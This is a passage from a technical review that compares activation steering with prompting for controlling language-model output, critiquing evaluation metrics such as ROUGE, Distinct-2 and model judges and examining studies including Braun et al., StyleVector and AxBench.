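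If the instruction gets the lowest ROUGE score, its summaries may still be the best, as GPT-3's were in the study by Goyal and colleagues. The result would show that the other two methods had learned more about the references. This can matter, for instance if a newspaper wants every summary in its house style. But then the fair comparison is with an instruction that describes the style, such as "Write about 20 words in the past tense and begin with who did what."

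If the vector shortens the summaries to about the length of the references, their ROUGE scores can rise even if the content is no better. Researchers can check for this by reporting the average length for each method, or by adding a word limit to every prompt, including the one used with the vector.

When steering is meant to change the style, the bias can lower the score of a successful result. Suppose the unsteered model reproduces the reference about the bank exactly, and a researcher wants a more cheerful version. Successful steering might produce "great news for savers: the bank raised interest rates on Monday". This contains the whole reference plus four words, and scores 14/18, or 0.78, on ROUGE-1, while the false sentence about a rate cut scores 0.86. A vector that did nothing would score 1, so a researcher who used ROUGE to choose the steering strength would choose zero.

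When a prompt is compared with a steering vector, the same bias would favour whichever has the weaker effect. A fall in ROUGE after steering could mean that the text has become worse or that the steering has worked, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

ROUGE is more informative when the reference has the intended style. If the task is to write an email as a particular person would, and the reference is the email that person sent, similar wording is evidence of success, but only weak evidence, because much of the overlap will come from names and subject matter that any competent draft would include.

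### What ROUGE is good for

ROUGE is simple, takes little compute, works in many languages with few changes, and doesn't need a second language model. Anyone with the same texts, software and settings will get the same score. But in 2023 Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores, and that many researchers had used software with errors. Even correct programs can differ in whether they treat "rate" and "rates" as the same word, and in whether they use the average or the maximum score when there are several reference texts.

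A sharp fall in ROUGE can also show that steering has broken the text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that ROUGE and BERTScore stayed flat when the sentiment of summaries was steered gently, then fell as stronger steering degraded the text. This check works best when comparing the same system at different steering strengths, because broken text can sometimes outscore a good sentence. An output of "rates" repeated seven times would score 0.14 on ROUGE-1 against the reference about the bank, slightly more than the true sentence about borrowing costs.

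Distinct-2, which Braun and colleagues also used, is safer because it measures repetition directly. It is the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. The true sentence has nine pairs, all different, and scores 1. The seven repeated words make six identical pairs and score 1/6. Distinct-2 needs no reference, so it doesn't penalise a change of style, but it can't show whether a sentence makes sense.

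A falling ROUGE score is stronger evidence that steering has harmed a summary than a steady score is that it hasn't. Braun and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model invent facts to suit the intended tone before its text became repetitive. An invented detail may change only a few words in a summary and so have little effect on the score.

### Biases of model judges

A model judge can recognise that "borrowing costs went up" matches the reference and "cut interest rates" doesn't. Judges often work without a reference, which avoids the bias towards its wording, but they have other biases. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported signs that judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position (often the first), and answers the judge model itself had written. The strength of these biases depends on the judge and its instructions.

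| | Word-overlap scores | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Penalise text much longer than the reference | May favour longer answers |
| Style | Favour the reference's wording | May favour the judge model's own style |
| Order of the answers | No effect | Can change which answer wins |
| False statements | Can miss a single wrong word | Can catch it, but also reject true answers |
| Repeatability | Exact with the same software and settings | Can vary with the judge's version and instructions |

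ROUGE and judges often have opposite biases on length. If a prompt produces longer answers than a steering vector, ROUGE may favour the vector and a judge may favour the prompt. A method that scores higher on both is less likely to owe its lead to length, although ROUGE and the judge could still share some other bias.

Researchers can reduce the effect of order by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. They can reduce the risk that a judge favors its own style by using one from a different developer, which matters most when the judge would otherwise be the model that wrote the prompt or the answers. They can also have people rate a sample without knowing which method produced each text. This check is important because judge models make mistakes, as GPT-4o mini did in *The Illusion of Progress*.

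However, a judge that disagrees with a person isn't always wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine summaries, some of them from SummEval, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original human labels about factual errors. They often agreed with the model when it gave reasons and pointed to the relevant passage. The explanations may have helped them notice real errors, or may simply have been persuasive.

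Automatic scores that compare a summary with the article rather than a reference summary do not necessarily solve the problems with word-overlap scores. Goyal and colleagues tested seven, five of them designed to detect factual errors, and none matched the readers' preferences on both news sources. GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles scored low for accuracy on several of them, although the researchers rarely found an error when they read the summaries. These scores tended to be higher for summaries that copied more of the article.

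### Matching the score to the question

A comparison of steering with prompting usually asks several questions at once, and they need separate scores.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the text have the intended style or topic? | A classifier or model judge for that property, checked against human ratings |
| Does it follow the reference's wording? | ROUGE or BLEU |
| Does it cover the same content in other words? | BERTScore as a rough guide; a judge or person with the reference for a firmer answer |
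| Is it true to the source? | People or a judge comparing each statement with the source |
| Has it become repetitive? | Distinct-2, or a sharp fall in ROUGE for the same system |
| Is it fluent? | Human or judge ratings of fluency |
| Which version would readers choose? | Blind comparisons by people, or by a judge that has matched people's choices on similar text |

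## Summaries, style and personalised text: experiments with reference texts

Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting on summarisation, where style, accuracy and fluency all matter. In a small model, a strong vector changed the summaries more than a prompt did, but vectors that strong tend to damage the text. In larger models, the two methods had about the same effect. Other researchers have reported that steering outperforms prompting on style and personalised writing, but they mostly compared it with prompts that contained far less information than the vector.

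### The summarisation experiment

Braun and colleagues used thirteen open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised messenger chats in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten, usually with 250 texts per test. They tried to change four properties of the summaries: focus on a given topic, sentiment, ease of reading and toxicity.

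Each steering vector was a difference in mean activations. For sentiment, readability and toxicity, it came from 100 pairs of texts written by Claude 3 Sonnet, such as a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject. For topics, it came from 49 pairs contrasting a description of the target topic with descriptions of other topics. The experimenters added the vectors in the middle-to-late layers at strengths from −5 to 5. They did not search thoroughly for the best layer, so more tuning might have improved the results.

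The neutral prompt for news was "Write a three sentence summary of the article." An encouraging prompt added a phrase such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", and a discouraging prompt asked for the opposite. The vectors were used with the neutral prompt. All the prompts ended in "Summary:", so both methods had this cue, but the vectors also used up to 100 pairs, while the prompts contained no examples.

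These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles:

| Method | Topic score | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Reading level (US school grade) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, strength −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 14.3 | 0.00 |
| Vector, strength −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| Discouraging prompt | 0.13 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 0.00 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 12.6 | 0.00 |
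| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 | 10.4 | 0.01 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 10.2 | 0.00 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 11.1 | 0.10 |

For reading level, "encouraging" means asking for simple language. The paper's main table averages a reading grade, where lower means simpler text, with a score where higher means simpler text, so the average is hard to interpret.

The encouraging prompt raised sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, slightly more than the steering vector did at strength 1. At strength 2, the vector raised it to 0.79. The vector also had a larger effect on topic than the prompt did at that strength, but the topic score mostly counts words associated with the topic, so a summary could score well just by repeating them. Prompting made the text more complex than steering did at either negative strength, and the two methods simplified it about equally.

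The sentiment scores average two classifiers that sometimes disagree, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, the discouraging prompt and the vector at strength −1 both score −0.30. But VADER, which relies on a list of positive and negative words, rated the prompted summaries more negative (−0.42 against −0.29), while the other classifier, a neural network, rated the steered ones more negative (−0.32 against −0.18).

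Neither method could make the small model toxic without harming the text. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid such language. Subtracting the toxicity vector had no measurable effect because the summaries weren't toxic to begin with.

### Larger models

According to the paper's abstract, prompting "offers weaker control" than steering. According to the results section, this is true only for smaller models, and the two methods are "on par for larger models". Both worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more, probably because these models follow instructions better. For example, prompting for a particular topic had no clear effect in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but worked in the 3-billion and 8-billion versions. The result for larger models is more relevant to most users.

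Even in the small model, steering's advantage comes from comparing a strong vector with a mild prompt. The experimenters could raise the steering strength freely, but they tested only one strength of prompt. A prompt that asked for every event to sound like good news might have scored well above 0.27, though it might also have produced a worse summary.

### Invented facts, then repetition

At high strengths, the models first invented facts that suited the target property, then repeated words associated with it. With the toxicity vector, the output could become a single swear word repeated over and over.

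One news article covered Finnair's statements about flying over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. The unsteered 1-billion-parameter model wrote that people had criticised the airline on social media. With the sentiment vector at strength 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

To measure this kind of error, Braun and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen news summaries for each setting and counted contradictions with the article. These are the counts for sentiment steering:

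| Model | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In total, there were 5 contradictions in 50 unsteered summaries and 26 in 100 steered ones. The counts are small, especially for the larger model, but steering in either direction raised them in both models. Readability steering did less harm. In the smaller model, the count rose from 4 to 7 when the vector made the language more complex, and to 5 when it made it simpler. This is plausible because making bad news sound cheerful sometimes requires changing the facts, while simplifying a sentence doesn't.

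In the 8-billion-parameter model, ROUGE stayed flat for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, although contradictions had already increased at both ends of that range. ROUGE therefore starts to fall only after the model starts inventing content, but the hand count covered too few strengths to show exactly where the inventing starts.

In a separate check, GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries at each steering strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The large changes in simplicity suggest these summaries came from readability steering.

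| Strength | Faithfulness to the article | Fluency | Simplicity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

At strength 0.5, the vector had already made the summaries about as simple as it ever would, with almost no loss of quality. Stronger steering mainly made them worse. These ratings can't show exactly how much quality was lost in reaching the sentiment score of 0.79, which concerns another property, but they suggest that quality begins to suffer well below strength 2.

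BERTScore is wrong in the opposite direction here. It fell by a tenth between strengths 0 and 1, probably because the simpler wording was less like the reference's, although the judge rated the summaries almost as faithful as before.

Prompts hardly affected any of the automatic quality scores, and Braun and colleagues conclude that prompting preserves quality much better than steering. They are probably right about fluency, since none of the prompts caused the kind of repetition seen with strong vectors. The conclusion is less certain for accuracy, because the hand count did not include prompted summaries and the automatic scores had not reflected the invented facts in the steered ones. A model prompted to emphasise positive outcomes in a grim article might also invent some.

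### Adding a prompt, or steering only some tokens

Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining steering with prompting, using an encouraging prompt for positive steering strengths and a discouraging one for negative strengths. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination moved sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the combination also produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone.

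Stronger steering does more damage to the text, so getting the same effect from a weaker vector should leave better text. This is the main reason Braun and colleagues recommend combining steering with a prompt. At equal steering strength, however, adding the prompt increased both the effect and the damage.

Some of the combination's advantage may come from the prompt alone. In the combined tests, the prompt changes from neutral to encouraging when the steering strength rises from 0 to 0.5, so their effects can't be separated at that step. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the encouraging prompt on its own moved sentiment by 0.35.

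Braun and colleagues also tried conditional steering. Before adding the vector at a token, the program measures where the token's activation lies along the line from the average negative training example to the average positive one. If the activation is already beyond the average positive example, the program doesn't add the vector.

On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, conditional steering reduced the damage to text quality but usually weakened control. Compared with steering every token at strength 1, the effect on sentiment was unchanged for chats and fell by 0.12 for news, and the effect on readability weakened on all three kinds of text. Conditional steering therefore trades control for quality, as lowering the strength does, and the experiment doesn't show that it works better.

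### Style vectors and a one-line prompt

In an earlier study, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler prompt. They made difference-in-means vectors by contrasting texts in one style with texts in others, using restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. They steered Alpaca-7B, an early open model trained to follow instructions, as it answered 50 factual questions and 49 questions that left room for opinion or description.

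The comparison prompt was the question plus "Write the answer in a [...] manner.", with the gap filled by one word such as "positive" or "angry", whereas the vectors came from collections of thousands of texts. Classifiers scored the sentiment or emotion of each response, without reference answers.

On the open questions, the vectors clearly changed the sentiment, but the prompt had almost no effect. Prompts that named an emotion worked much better. The weak result for sentiment may therefore be due more to the prompt's wording than to prompting itself, since "in a positive manner" gives a model little idea of what to write.

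The vectors also captured more than style. When a vector made from positive restaurant reviews steered an answer about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. A sentiment classifier would give this answer a high positive score, but the score would not reflect the change of subject. At high steering strengths, some outputs became nonsense, such as "sadly" repeated many times.

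Konen and colleagues argue that steering's main advantage is fine control, because a vector can have any strength, whereas a prompt changes in steps, such as from "positive" to "very positive". A follow-up study with a Llama 3 model, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), found that people do notice such gradations. Its 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of text steered towards six emotions at eight strengths between 0 and 0.35.

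Steering strengths of about 0.15 reliably made the intended emotion more noticeable while the text remained easy to understand. The effect was largest for disgust and fear, and very small for surprise. The amount of training text doesn't explain this pattern, because disgust and fear had fewer than 900 Reddit comments each, while surprise had more than 5,800.

These ratings are better evidence that steering changes what readers perceive than classifier scores are. But the experiment varied only the emotion and the steering strength, so it doesn't show whether a prompt asking for slight, moderate or intense fear would have given similar control.

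### In-context vectors

In 2023, Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou proposed in-context vectors as a substitute for worked examples. To make a model less toxic, a researcher takes pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, records the activations for each, and finds the main direction in which the pairs differ. The researcher then adds the resulting vector at every layer and every token.

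In their detoxification and sentiment tests, Liu and colleagues put "Paraphrase:" after the sentence to encourage the model to reword it, so the vector only had to influence how the model reworded it. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, removed this cue to measure the vector's effect alone. They placed each sentence in a bare question-and-answer layout and used classifiers to judge whether the output was safe or positive.

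These results are for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, with steering vectors made from pairs in the same question-and-answer layout. Distinct-2 is scored out of 100 here, and lower scores mean more repetitive text.

| Task | Success with no vector | Success with vector | Distinct-2 with no vector | Distinct-2 with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove toxicity | 67.2% | 96.2% | 84.5 | 50.6 |
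| Make a negative review positive | 23.8% | 86.5% | 91.7 | 71.8 |

The gains are large, but so is the damage to fluency. The success rates also leave out the most repetitive outputs, because Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs above a minimum level of variety. They reported a vector if at least 60% of its outputs passed. In the worst case, where only 60% passed, a success rate of 86.5% would mean that only 52% of all outputs were both varied enough to grade and positive. Vectors made from plain pairs, without the question-and-answer layout, harmed fluency much less but steered somewhat less well.

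In the baseline, the model was given an angry restaurant review after "Q:" and had to continue after "A:", with no examples and no instruction to write something positive. The experiment therefore shows only that the vector works better than no guidance. Because the vector is meant to replace worked examples, a fair test would compare it with a prompt containing the same pairs, perhaps with a request to rewrite the review in a positive tone.

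In-context vectors were also sensitive to the format of the pairs used to make them. On a task of capitalising a word, the model scored 28.8% without steering, 25.9% with a vector made from plain pairs, and 66.5% with one made from pairs in the question-and-answer layout. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither in-context vectors nor function vectors can yet replace worked examples in general.

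### Writing like a particular person

Steering might be more useful for a style that is hard to put into words, such as one person's way of writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called StyleVector in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. The reference texts were each user's own writing, so ROUGE is more informative here than in most tests of style.

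For each of a user's past texts, GPT-3.5 wrote a generic version in response to the same request, such as another headline for the same article. The user's vector is the difference between the mean activations for the user's texts and those for the generic ones.

The researchers added this vector at one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for every token it generated. They chose the layer and strength for each task on validation data.

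In the prompting baseline, the prompt included two of the user's past texts, which a search program chose for their similarity to the new request. The vector used the user's entire history. The table shows ROUGE-L scores out of 100, and its fourth column gives the score for the better of two search programs.

| Task | Average past texts per user | No personal texts | Two texts in the prompt | Style vector |
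|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 120 | 20.56 | 20.35 | 20.60 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 12.99 | 12.56 | 13.61 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 13.80 | 13.91 | 14.48 |
| News headlines | 287 | 3.98 | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| Paper titles | 90 | 10.86 | 9.19 | 13.66 |
| Tweets | 18 | 25.06 | 25.71 | 28.27 |

The vector scored highest on all six tasks, including on METEOR, another overlap score, which credits related words as well as exact matches. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 8%, which matches the gain over the model with no personal texts. The gain was negligible on abstracts and headlines and about three points on titles and tweets.

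The two retrieved texts were a poor baseline, because they lowered the ROUGE-L score on three of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search selects texts by subject, so they may not be typical of the user's style. This is a good argument against choosing examples that way, but a prompt could contain more texts or more typical ones. Headlines in this dataset average about ten words, so dozens would have fit. The finetuning baseline, a separate LoRA for each user, used the same history as the vector and still had a lower ROUGE-L score than the vector on every task. That makes it less likely that the vector scored higher only because it had more data, but it doesn't show how a prompt with more of the history would have done.

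The headline scores are too low to support strong conclusions about style. Two ten-word headlines that share one word score 10, so an average of 4 means most outputs either shared no words with the user's headline or were much longer than it.

The vector also contrasts a person with GPT-3.5, so it mixes the user's own style with whatever distinguishes human headlines or titles in general from a chatbot's, such as being shorter. This general difference could help explain the large gain on paper titles, which leave little room for individual style. Steering with another user's vector would help separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues did find that users' vectors formed groups with recognisable habits, so the vectors probably contain some information about individual style.

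However, many of these habits are easy to describe. One group of users often started headlines with a number and ended them with a note in brackets. Another user often wrote a colon followed by "Tips for". Given an article about teenagers and the internet, the steered model produced a headline that fits this pattern, "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". A capable model could read the user's old headlines and describe the pattern in one sentence for the prompt. This would be a much stronger baseline than two old headlines on a similar subject.

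StyleVector has a clearer advantage in storage. One user's vector takes 0.01 megabytes, compared with 17 for a LoRA and up to 0.83 for the stored texts needed for retrieval. Steering was faster than prompting with retrieved texts for headlines (10.3 seconds each, compared with 12.5) but slower for reviews (11.8 seconds, compared with 8.2).

Later methods are meant to make the vectors more specific. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) computes a separate style vector for each cluster of examples instead of averaging over all of them. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) splits style into aspects, such as simple versus complex and figurative versus literal. For each aspect, it contrasts a text in the target style with a paraphrase that has the opposite quality, which should remove much of the general difference between human and chatbot writing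 from the vector. Splitting style into named aspects also makes a better prompt easier to write, because an instruction could refer to each aspect by name.

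## AxBench: open-ended answers scored by a language model

The tests on summaries and style mostly compared steering with prompts that nobody had worked hard to write. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used stronger prompts and a much larger test, comparing steering, prompting and finetuning on hundreds of concepts. A language model wrote the prompts, and a model judge scored the open-ended answers. Prompting came first on average, and on the larger of the two models tested it led every other method by a wide margin. The benchmark favors prompts in some ways, and a few of the steering methods did badly partly because of how Wu and colleagues set them up, but later tests of the same kinds of vector have mostly produced similar results.

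### How the benchmark works

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to split a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can use each feature's direction as a steering vector. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features with short descriptions, most of them written by language models.

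Wu and colleagues used these descriptions as their concepts. Examples include "biographical information about a person" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". They steered the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, each at two layers, and drew 500 concepts for each of the four settings. For each concept, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers that work the concept into a reply to some instruction. The model to be steered supplies another 72 answers, written normally. These 144 examples are the training data.
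2. Each steering method makes a vector, and each finetuning method trains the model. For prompting, GPT-4o mini turns the concept's description into an instruction, which goes before the user's request.
3. The model answers ten requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user instructions, in at most 128 tokens. With steering, it answers each request at 14 different strengths.
4. GPT-4o mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent.
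5. The researchers choose the best strength for that concept on five of the requests and report the scores on the other five.

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, as does one that answers the question well but leaves the concept out.

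In one test, the 9-billion-parameter model had to explain natural selection while expressing the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". A prompt written by GPT-4o mini told the model to bring in positive feelings even where they seemed unrelated, and gave an example about the weather. The prompted model wrote a warm but accurate paragraph about birds' beaks, which was rated 1 for the concept and 2 for everything else, giving it an overall score of 1.5. With the SAE vector, the model's answer scored 1.2. It began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm, as if natural selection were an organized event.

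### Prompting first, most steering far behind

These are the average scores out of 2:

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
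| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

A prompt has no layer, so prompting's two scores for each model come from different lists of concepts.

With ratings of 0, 1 or 2, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with SAE features scored zero. For difference in means, the figure is at least 76%. With prompting, at least a quarter of the smaller model's answers also scored zero.

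Prompting scored about 0.36 points higher on the larger model, but the steering methods barely improved or got worse. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improved more with model size than steering did.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as finetuning, but it learns a change to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is a form of steering by the usual definition. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also classes it as steering. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method matched prompting on the 2-billion-parameter model, with scores less than 0.01 apart at either layer, but was still about 0.3 points behind on the larger model.

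Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect its concept in a text. Difference in means did best, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance), slightly ahead of asking a language model, at 0.93. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on the activations, also reached 0.94. But steering with the probe's direction scored only 0.098, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at making a model write about it.

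### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is their attempt to learn one vector that does both jobs. During training, the method first measures how strongly each token's activation hᵢ points along the vector w:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

It then averages the k largest of these values and adds w times that average to every token. If the values for five tokens are 0, 4, 1, 2 and 0, and k is 2, every token gets 3w. Training adjusts w so that this addition makes the model give a high probability to the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty keeps the values small on the remaining tokens, so that they are large only in the few places where the concept appears. After training, the researchers use w like any other steering vector, with a fixed strength.

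A difference in means, by contrast, is computed only from average activations, without checking what the model will write. Training on the output seems to help a lot, since ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high on average as difference in means.

Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 competitive with prompting on the 2-billion-parameter model. This description is fair at layer 10, where ReFT-r1 reached 91% of prompting's score, but at layer 20 it reached 70%. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it reached 59% and 37% at the two layers tested. Researchers have since trained vectors that score higher on the benchmark.

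Training on the output does not guarantee success, however. Another vector in the benchmark, trained only to make the example answers likely, had the lowest average score, 0.026, probably because of a problem with the set-up. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which reuses the benchmark's concept list with new training data, the same kind of vector raised the concept rating by 0.71 points on the smaller model, though it also made the answers less relevant and less fluent.

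Wu and colleagues also tested steering with the same information that the prompt had. They trained a model on about 16,000 concepts to turn a written description directly into a ReFT-r1 vector, then tested it on concepts it had not seen. At layer 20, these vectors scored 0.415 on the smaller model and 0.466 on the larger one. Prompting from descriptions of the same kind scored 0.731 and 1.075. A written description can therefore be turned into a vector, but at this stage the vectors were much less effective than prompting.

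### Which method the design favours

Steering had the advantage in tuning. Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, but used the prompts as GPT-4o mini wrote them. The plain-language summary of *AxBench* credits "well-crafted prompts", but the paper describes no testing or revision of them. A few rounds of revision might have widened prompting's lead.

The tuning was also rough. Wu and colleagues scored only five answers per concept at each strength, so the best-scoring strength sometimes came out on top by chance. They also lacked the computing power to tune the training settings for ReFT-r1 and the probe on steering, so they chose those settings by how well the vectors detected concepts. Detection predicted steering only weakly, so better settings for steering may well exist.

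The training data put difference in means at a particular disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers containing the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the vector partly represents the difference between the two models' writing. The subject matter also differed: for a programming concept, all the positive examples were responses to programming requests, but most of the negative ones were responses to ordinary questions.

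*Does Steering Break Your Model?* removes this flaw, because there one model wrote both answers in each pair, in reply to the same instruction. It also includes a second prompt, made by putting the concept into a fixed template. These are the changes in each rating on the 2-billion-parameter model, for 50 concepts:

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
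| Fixed template | +0.77 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Difference in means | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

Difference in means still did worse than prompting when it used the cleaner pairs. Even the fixed template added more than twice as much of the concept, with about the same loss of relevance and almost no loss of fluency. The experimenters used one steering strength for all concepts, so tuning it for each concept would have helped steering somewhat. The template also did worse than the model-written prompt, which shows that the wording of the prompt matters and that AxBench compared steering against a demanding baseline.

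The concepts are a more serious problem. A Neuronpedia description is a language model's guess about a feature, and may be wrong or too vague. If a feature labelled "rental services" really responds to the word "equipment", its vector will add mentions of equipment and score zero, while the prompt follows the label and succeeds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect this. On the smaller model, the SAEs were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on the version of Gemma without chat training. But bad labels can't explain the low score for difference in means, which doesn't use SAE features. Its training examples came from the same description that the prompt's writer saw.

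The task probably also favors prompting, because it is easy to ask for a given subject to be mentioned, and chat models have been trained extensively to follow instructions. Steering's supporters hope it will help more when the desired output is hard to describe, such as one person's style, or when a user wants slightly more of some quality, but AxBench tests neither case. Very few people need what it does test, such as mentioning rental services while explaining natural selection, so a method's score is only a rough guide to how well it would work in a real product.

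It is harder to tell whether the 128-token limit favors steering or prompting. Many answers stop mid-sentence, so a concept that would have appeared later counts as missing. In longer answers, a steering vector added at every token has more chances to cause repetition, but a prompted model may also follow its instruction less closely after a thousand words.

None of the judge's ratings covered factual accuracy. For relevance, the judge was instructed to consider only whether the answer was on the same topic as the request. A steered answer that gets its facts wrong can therefore score 2. Since strong vectors made models invent facts in the summarisation tests, the benchmark may understate the harm that steering does.

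### Better features for sparse autoencoders

Several researchers thought AxBench had tested SAEs unfairly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that it used the wrong features. Some features mainly register what is in the input, others mainly affect which words come next, and few do both. When they strongly amplified a feature of the first kind, which is active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the input. A feature of the second kind, for hair, produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

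Arad and colleagues find features of the second kind by giving each feature an output score. They work out which words the feature's direction should favour, amplify the feature while the model processes the text "In my experience,", and check how likely those words become. Scoring a feature takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

They then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model, leaving out features with low output scores.

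| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The best SAE features did about as well as ReFT-r1, and about half as well as prompting. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but the second row shows that some of it came before any filtering, so that part must be due to other differences in how they steered. Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the filtered average covers only the concepts that the SAE steers best, while prompting's average covers all 500.

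Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the labels were a problem as well as the features, so they replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags, such as "baseball" and "mlb", that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and recorded how often each SAE feature was active in each post. They labeled a feature with a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

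They then steered the model with each feature at 20 strengths on 20 AlpacaEval requests, using some requests to choose the strength and others to score it. With the tags from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had on this model in AxBench (roughly 0.6). Prompting still scored higher on the same tags and requests.

Most of the gain seems to come from the better labels and features. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and those features' Neuronpedia labels, their scores were similar to those in *AxBench*, so their steering method was no better in itself. They write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, which would have been a real handicap, but *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept.

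How much this result strengthens the case for SAEs depends on their intended use. SAEs were appealing partly because they need no labelled data, but this method needs thousands of posts that people have tagged. It also starts from the features and keeps the clearest 50 matches, whereas a user starts from a concept and needs a feature for it, which may not exist. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than the one with prompting, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the simple tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, and LoRA might have too. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well.

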